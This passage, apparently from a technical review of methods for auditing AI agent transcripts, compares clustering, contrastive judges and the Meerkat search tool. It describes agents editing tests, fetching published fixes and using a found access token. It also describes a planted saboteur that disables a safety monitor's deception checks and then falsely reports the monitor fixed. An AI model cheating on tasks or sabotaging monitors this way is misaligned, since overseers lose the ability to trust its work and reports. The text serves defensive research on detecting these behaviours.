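| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, best setting | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a marked action 6 to 23 times sooner than random order did. A reader would have to read less than 5% of the length of an average transcript before finding the first one.

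The second row is the most informative. It shows a version of the method that keeps the map and the density of the target group but leaves out the other groups, so it favours whatever the target group does most. On Commit0 and SWE-bench this worked almost as well as the full method. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where marked actions were a small part of what the agent did. Even there, results without the comparison varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72 around an average of 62. The evidence that comparing groups helps therefore comes mainly from one of the three tests.

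Choosing actions only by how far apart they were on the map did worse than random order in all three tests, because it favours isolated, unusual actions. Removing the summaries hurt most on SWE-bench, where the list became no better than random. Without summaries, the map probably groups actions by project and tool. Replacing GPT-5.2 and the default embedding model with two cheaper models from 2024 made little difference, which suggests that the order of steps matters more than the quality of each model.

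The researchers fitted HDBSCAN to the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They gave HDBSCAN an advantage by using the minimum cluster size that produced the best average rank, but it still came last on SWE-bench. An action can fit poorly because it belongs to a habit peculiar to this model or because it is a one-off typing mistake, and this use of HDBSCAN can't separate the two. Hodoscope's gap, by contrast, is large only where the target group has many actions and the others have few.

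Hodoscope's advantage shrinks further down the list. The first 20 actions on its SWE-bench list included 1.3 marked actions on average, compared with 0.7 on a random list. The smaller advantage is partly deliberate, because the distance factor shifts the list toward other kinds of conduct after the first few examples.

### How rare the targets were

Random order gives away how common the marked actions were. If M of N actions are marked, the first one in a random order appears on average at position

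$$\frac{N+1}{M+1}$$

which is close to one divided by the prevalence. Average ranks of 6, 91 and 29 therefore imply prevalences of about 17%, 1.1% and 3.4%. The counts that Zhong and colleagues give in their appendix agree.

| Test | Marked actions | Prevalence among actions | Expected random rank | Measured random rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 163 of 940 | 17.3% | 5.7 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 297 of 26,375 | 1.1% | 89 | 91 |
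| SWE-bench | 132 of 4,006 | 3.3% | 30 | 29 |

The SWE-bench rule marks more than the 79 actions in the cluster because it counts "git show" as well as "git log". It also marks these commands when the agent ran them for an innocent reason.

None of these targets is rare by the standard of the running example, where the target makes up 0.004% of actions, about 280 times less than on ImpossibleBench. The 1.1% figure for ImpossibleBench also understates how common cheating was, because it is a share of actions. Most transcripts of the one-off tasks in the original study contained cheating.

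If the 500,000 actions were in random order, the first cheat would appear at about the 23,800th action. If Hodoscope's best improvement carried over, the first cheat would appear at about the 1,000th. But the improvement would probably be much smaller because of how the densities work.

The hills that the software places on the actions have a width h, which it sets to 1.06σn^(−1/5), where n is the number of actions in the group and σ is the spread of the map. Suppose a share q of the group's actions all lie on one spot, and the rest are spread evenly over a disc. The height of the resulting peak relative to the background is

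$$\frac{q/(2\pi h^2)}{1/(4\pi\sigma^2)}=\frac{2q\sigma^2}{h^2}\approx1.8\,q\,n^{2/5}$$

This figure is about 1.2 for the test edits on ImpossibleBench, so the peak could be slightly higher than everything around it, but it is only about 0.014 for the 20 cheats. If the group reads files 2% more often than the others in some busy part of the map, that harmless difference produces a larger gap than the cheating. The estimate is rough because real maps are uneven, and it favours the method by assuming that all 20 edits land on the same spot, which they would not.

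### Strategies that the first hit doesn't count

A method gets a perfect first-hit rank if it finds one strategy immediately, even if it misses five others. On ImpossibleBench, only edits to test files counted as hits, because the other three strategies are hard to recognise with a fixed rule. The first-hit figures for that benchmark therefore don't measure how well a method finds those three.

The researchers' own exploration went further, but the clusters they name cover only three of the four strategies, leaving out redefined comparisons. Yet in the *ImpossibleBench* paper, GPT-5 used each of the four strategies in more than 14% of its classified cheats on the conflicting tasks. Perhaps the redefinitions were grouped with other edits to source files, since "changed how a class compares values" could also describe honest work.

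Investigators who find one exploit can also stop looking too soon. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it cleaned up the local copies of the projects, agents looked for the project and its reference solution on GitHub instead. One agent tried to download the whole Django project to search its history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup, which removes all git history after the date of the original bug report and allows no network access.

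### Giving the examples to a judge

Once a person has found a new exploit, a judge can look for it in every transcript. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples from their maps to a judge's instructions. The instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and said that modifying tests is never acceptable. The table gives the AUROC and the recall at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over transcripts from three models.

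| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weak judges somewhat but cut the strongest judge's recall from 86% to 58%. In the running example, that judge would catch about 12 of the 20 cheats instead of 17. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it may have focused on the particular tricks in the examples and reasoned less broadly, even though the prompt described the examples as non-exhaustive.

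The study tested only one set of six examples, so a different six might have done less harm. The examples also came from the same benchmark as the test, which may have inflated the weaker judges' gains. A developer with a strong judge would do better to use the examples in a separate check than to add them to the general instructions.

### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of groups largely determines what the map can show. According to the tool's documentation, users can group actions by model, score, task or any other recorded field. Zhong and colleagues also write there that they find the interactive map more effective than the ranked list, so the first-hit ranks measure the approach they consider less effective.

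Without a second group there is no gap to compute, and the method falls back on the second row of the ranking table. It also loses strength when the other groups share the habit. If a share q of the target group's actions use a trick, and m of the other K − 1 groups use it equally often, the gap shrinks to

$$q\left(1-\frac{m}{K-1}\right)$$

On Commit0, seven equally guilty models among the other 14 would have halved the gap, and 14 would have removed it.

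This is a realistic worry, because some exploits have become common. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the code-editor company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its maximum effort setting. The model found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the git history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

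A map that compared only Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 might not reveal the habit, because both seem to have it. Adding Opus 4.6 would probably reveal it. This makes older models useful for comparison, but they also differ from new ones in many harmless ways, and those differences all show up in red too.

Jain's experiment suggests also comparing transcripts from the same model with and without a possible loophole. Using the same model removes most differences in style, so the remaining differences are more likely to concern the loophole. However, someone has to suspect the loophole first, just as someone had to build tasks that invite cheating for ImpossibleBench.

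A strategy confined to a single run may form no visible cluster, but a single run can also produce a misleading one. If an agent stuck in a loop repeats one harmless command 300 times, all 300 actions would land on nearly the same spot, although they come from only one transcript. A reader should check how many different runs a red area contains before treating it as a habit of the model.

### Judges that read transcripts in sets

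Comparison may also help the judge. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether judges detect more cheating when they read several transcripts together. Their benchmark, TRACE, shares its name with an unrelated detection method in the gradient fingerprint study. It has 517 transcripts, of which 249 are honest and 268 contain one or more of 54 kinds of reward hack.

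Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the synthetic transcripts as conversations between a user and a coding agent, under instructions to make each hack subtle and let it emerge gradually. Three software engineers reviewed them, and about 81% of the transcripts passed. The transcripts average 26 messages, which is short for an agent transcript.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in sets. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points from single transcripts to sets of ten. When it read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

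Deshpande and colleagues define the detection rate as macro F1, which here means the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising honest transcripts. The paper sometimes wrongly describes it as the share of hacks caught. On single transcripts, GPT-5.2 scored below the 50% or so that random guessing would get on an even mix. A judge that calls nearly everything honest gets such a score. On TRACE's mix, a judge with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught about 35%.

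The paper reports a different measure, the match rate, for set size and the share of honest transcripts. The match rate is an F1 score for whether the judge's description fits the right kind of hack.

| What varied | Values tested | Effect on the match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per set | 1, 5, 10 | 0.35 to 0.41 for single transcripts, about 35% better at five, little further gain at ten |
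| Share of honest transcripts | 25%, 50%, 90% | Higher for every judge at 90% than at 25% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's 61% match rate for GPT-5.2 on single transcripts, which counts only correctly detected hacks, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

Part of the gain may also come from the wording of the prompt. The published version includes instructions to compare transcripts and identify outliers, which make little sense when the judge sees only one. Because TRACE covers 37 areas of engineering, the tasks in a set are mostly unrelated. Ten attempts at the same task would be easier to compare, and developers have such sets from reinforcement learning.

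Judges were much better at naming mechanical tricks, such as edited tests, than hacks that depend on the purpose of the task, such as misusing a tool to obtain the answer. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the work or the agent had been open about it. Comparing transcripts doesn't remove this tendency, because an agent's excuse is just as persuasive when a judge reads ten transcripts together.

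The result for honest transcripts is encouraging for finding rare strategies, but the highest share of honest transcripts tested was 90%, or one hack in a set of ten. At a prevalence of 0.2%, if the 10,000 transcripts in the running example were split into sets of ten, about 980 of the 1,000 sets would contain no cheating. A judge told to find outliers may still pick one from an honest set. If it did so in only one such set in ten, it would raise 98 false alarms, about five for each of the 20 cheats.

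## Using clusters to guide an agent's search, 2026

A judge that reads transcripts in sets can compare related ones only if they are in the same set. Meerkat, a tool that Stein, Brown and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses clusters to help an AI agent decide which transcripts to read together. The agent receives a rule and a map of the clusters, then chooses which transcripts to open. Because the clusters are only a guide, the agent may find a rare strategy even if that strategy has no cluster of its own.

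### Evidence spread over several transcripts

Meerkat looks for a set of transcripts that together break a rule stated in plain language. If T is the whole collection and φ is the rule, the target is a set W such that

$$W\subseteq T\quad\text{and}\quad W\text{, read together, violates }\varphi$$

W can have a single member, such as a run in which the agent rewrote its tests. But some violations don't show in any one transcript. For example, a company might require a second person to approve every code change. In one transcript an agent writes a change, and in another an agent approves it from a different account. Each transcript looks routine. A reader can tell that nobody independent reviewed the change only by seeing both and realising that the same system controls both accounts.

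*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the same situation for a harmful job divided among several agents, where the transcripts reveal the harm only when read together. A monitor that reads each agent's transcript separately can miss the harm, just as it can when it reads a conversation one message at a time. METR suggests looking for odd patterns of failure to detect sandbagging, and these patterns are also joint evidence.

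Checking every possible set of transcripts is impractical because 10,000 transcripts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Dividing them into 100 clusters of 100 and comparing only within clusters leaves 495,000 pairs, about a hundredth as many. This misses any violation whose two halves are in different clusters, so it helps if the agent can also look across clusters.

### From the cluster tree to a verdict

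Meerkat embeds each transcript and arranges the embeddings in a tree using hierarchical clustering. The agent receives the rule and the tree. It can inspect a branch, open some of its transcripts, compare them with others and follow up whatever looks suspicious. At the end, it scores each transcript for relevance to a violation.

The published code, BrachioLab's *Meerkat*, adds a step before clustering in which a language model scores every transcript against the rule. This model can be cheaper than the one that runs the agent. The agent can use these scores as well as the clusters, but the documentation describes both as search aids, not proof. The final verdict is "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", with a confidence score for the whole collection, a short reason and citations to particular transcripts. The code requests scores for individual transcripts only if the verdict is "fail".

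Clusters don't help the agent much if it samples evenly from them. Suppose the agent in the running example opens five random transcripts from each of 100 clusters of 100. If the 20 cheats are in 20 different clusters, it has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, the same as if it had picked 500 transcripts at random from the whole collection. If all 20 are in one cluster, the chance rises only to 68%. To do better, the agent needs evidence of where to read further, such as a high initial score or a small branch that contains mostly cheats.

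Once the agent has found one cheat, though, it doesn't need the clusters to find the rest, because the code gives it a text search program and Python. If it sees that a run passed because the model replaced a test with a line that always succeeds, it can search the other 9,999 transcripts for similar lines. Some of the matches will be innocent, and some cheats will use different wording, but the agent can read the matches and refine the search. Unlike ordinary clustering, this method may therefore work even if the cheats aren't close together, as long as one of them is easy to notice.

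### Tests with known violations

Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections where they already knew which transcripts were part of a violation. They compared it with judges that read one transcript at a time and with an agent that searched without clusters. Meerkat outperformed them most when the evidence was spread over several transcripts. In the hardest setting, misuse in biology, Meerkat's average precision was 0.142 and the other methods' was near zero.

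An average precision of 0.142 is far from reliable detection. A ranking could get this score if about one in seven transcripts were relevant all the way down to the last relevant one. With 20 relevant transcripts, a ranking that put three at the very top and scattered the other 17 among thousands of harmless ones would score about 0.15. This second ranking would be more useful for finding a first lead but less useful for finding every case.

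The gain was small for reward hacking. This makes sense because cheating of the kind in ImpossibleBench and TRACE usually happens within a single run, where a good judge can already detect it. The biology result is therefore a poor guide to how much Meerkat would improve on a judge for the 20 cheats in the running example.

The failure of the agent without clusters shows that giving a capable agent many transcripts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the clusters put related transcripts together. The agent may have run out of time or context, and almost any way of organizing the transcripts might have helped it. A stricter test would give two agents the same budget and initial scores, but give one the real tree and the other a tree of randomly chosen groups. If the agent with the real tree still did much better, the difference would be due to grouping by similarity.

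Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used a related method on live traffic, with three of the same researchers. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the software adds the request to the cluster with the closest centre. A second model reads the most suspicious requests in a cluster together if the sum of the k highest scores passes a threshold τ:

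$$\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}s_i>\tau$$

For example, if k is 5 and τ is 2, five requests that each score 0.45 add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, though none would cause much concern alone. The second model also reads any request that scores high on its own.

The researchers mixed misuse that was spread over several accounts into harmless conversations, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a misuse campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

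| Harmless per harmful conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Clusters helped at both ratios, but Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. More harmless traffic also means more false alarms. In one of their examples, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4.3% would mean refusals in about 1,170 of the harmless ones. About 1% of these conversations are harmful, five times the prevalence of cheating in the running example.

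### Cheating on public benchmarks

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on real benchmark transcripts, without a list of the violations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Meerkat showed that the top-ranked entry had received some of the answers from its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. Correcting for this lowered the entry's score from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank to 14th.

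According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, an agent called ForgeCode starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers changed those attempts' scores to 0.

It is hard to say whether this strategy came from the model or from the people who submitted the agent. Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, from cheating, in which the people who submit an agent alter the benchmark or supply answers. It lists ForgeCode under cheating, for which it normally removes a submission, but applied its penalty for reward hacking instead. A model that follows a solution it finds in its own notes may not be trying to deceive anyone. The shortcut makes the score wrong either way, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is misaligned.

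The shortcut was not rare within that entry either. The drop of 10.1 points is about an eighth of the original score, so someone reading the entry's successful runs at random would probably have come across the answers soon. But they would have had to choose this entry from the whole leaderboard and pay attention to a notes file that looked like part of the normal setup.

The second finding concerns CyBench, a set of 40 exercises in which an agent attacks a practice system to recover a hidden string. Among 464 successful runs, Stein and colleagues found 16 (3.4%) that had succeeded by cheating. An earlier audit by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had identified four cheating runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent found the answer or a walkthrough online.

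"Four times" compares counts from two different collections, not rates. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that CAISI found cheating in at least 0.3% of its CyBench transcripts, a percentage that includes failed runs. If four cases are 0.3% of the collection, it holds roughly 1,300 transcripts. Dividing 3.4% by 0.3% gives about 11, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the 3.4% counts only successful runs. Finding out whether Meerkat detects more cheating than CAISI's tool would require running both on the same transcripts.

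CAISI's audit also found cheating about as rare as in the running example. In at least 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, agents had passed by disabling checks in the tests. CAISI used an AI tool to search its past transcripts, since spot checks can miss cheating this rare. The result shows that such a search can find cases this rare, but not how many it missed.

Newer models may cheat more often on such tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in later AISI tests tried to get around the rules of cybersecurity exercises. CAISI's earlier audit found no successful online lookups on CyBench by nine of the models it tested.

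Meerkat also found the first reported case of reward hacking on BountyBench, a benchmark built around security flaws in real software. A single case shows that the benchmark can be exploited, but gives almost no information about how often this happens.

A plain judge can produce similar lists when the evidence is contained in a single run. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, GPT-5.6 Sol read 500 passing transcripts along with the task descriptions, reference solutions and test results. It flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as reward hacking. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token on the machine and used it to download the solution.

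All 24 flagged transcripts came from 10 of the 89 tasks. If those tasks had an average number of passes, they would account for about 56 of the 500 passing transcripts, and about 43% of those 56 would be flagged. Grouping transcripts by task would therefore have guided the search very well here, without embeddings. Searching for the word "Jackpot" would also have helped, since it appeared in four passing transcripts and the judge flagged all four.

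### When the search finds nothing

An agent's search can give different results each time, even with the same transcripts and rule. On one hard case, Meerkat found the violation in only 10% of attempts. More reasoning raised this to 50%, so half of the audits would still have missed it.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on this success rate. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the collection contains a violation, and s the chance that the audit finds it if it does. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a violation after a clean result is

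$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+1-p}$$

If p is 50% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 33% when s is 50%, but only to 47% when s is 10%. An audit with an s of 10% is therefore hardly worth running for reassurance.

Repeating the audit raises the chance of finding the violation. If the attempts were independent, five would give at least a 95% chance of finding it at a success rate of 50% per attempt, while 29 would be needed at 10%. But repeated attempts are seldom fully independent. If every relevant transcript has a low initial score, or the clustering scatters those transcripts, each new attempt starts with the same problem. Changing the embedding model or the wording of the rule between attempts would probably be more informative than running the same search again.

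The variation can also create false differences between models. If two models cheat in the same way and an audit has a 50% chance of catching each, half the time it will catch exactly one of them and the other will look honest. Anyone who uses such audits to compare models should therefore publish how often a repeated search gives the same verdict.

### The rule has to come first

Hodoscope can show a reader recurring behaviour that nobody has described, while Meerkat runs a directed search that needs a rule to start. BrachioLab advises users to be concrete about the behaviour they want to rule out. In its example, the agent must not exploit "evaluation artifacts, hidden tests, or verifier-specific shortcuts" instead of solving the task.

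That rule specifies the kind of wrongdoing but not its form, so it covers git history, notes files and tests that always succeed without mentioning any of them. A broader rule, such as "no cheating", leaves more open but gives the agent less help with borderline cases. Someone who suspects that agents take shortcuts but doesn't know which ones may therefore lose little by having to write a rule.

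They lose more if the misconduct is of another kind. A search for exploited tests could miss an agent that fails deliberately, because that agent gains nothing from a shortcut. It could also miss an agent that solves the task honestly and then invents a user's approval. A team could run a separate search for each concern, but it would still have to choose the concerns in advance. Asking for "anything unusual" would avoid that choice but would again turn up many harmless oddities.

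The agent also has to recognise that an act breaks the rule. Comparing transcripts can't help if the agent considers the trick legitimate wherever it appears. Transluce accepted having to rely on an agent's judgement in a similar way when it began directing Docent's users to analyses planned by a coding agent.

Stein and colleagues found that an adversary who knows how the system works can degrade its detection.

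### Three planted saboteurs

An exercise at Anthropic shows how an automated audit can find the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and asked an auditor to pick them out of a group that also included two harmless models. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code.

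The researchers trained the three saboteurs on responses from a model they had instructed to sabotage tasks, after removing the instructions and the model's private reasoning. They told the model to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to sabotage subtly for the other two, though some of the responses for those two were still blatant. None of the three was trained to hide from an audit.

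An automated auditing agent then tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, based on roughly 700 starting instructions. It scored every conversation on several kinds of bad behaviour and wrote a report on each model. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the functions that check for deception and self-preservation return empty lists, so they could no longer detect anything, and then reported that the monitor was fixed.

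On its own, the automated auditor identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. The other two had average scores no worse than those of the harmless models. The auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries and scores for individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined its results from thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other, more erratic misbehaviour.

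As with Clio's concern scores, an average can hide a few serious cases. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08, but sorting the transcripts with the highest score first would put those 20 at the top.

The human auditor, Sam Bowman, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. Two hours gives an average of 24 minutes per model, enough to read only a few transcripts at five minutes each. Bowman was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. Many of the incriminating examples had high scores for bizarre behaviour, a category that doesn't mention sabotage.

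The two harmless models used for comparison misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hid the two less destructive saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released one. But comparing all five models with the released one would have made the harmless ones look suspicious too.

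The exercise didn't test clustering, but an agent that searches with a cluster tree could lose evidence in the same way if it summarises each branch and then summarises the summaries. If the agent kept the highest-scoring transcripts from every branch, with their citations, a person could check them even if the overall report called the model harmless.

This remedy works only if some individual transcripts look bad. If the sabotage always looks like an honest mistake, the researchers agree with METR that an auditor might have to study performance across many tasks. They haven't seen their current auditing agents do this effectively.
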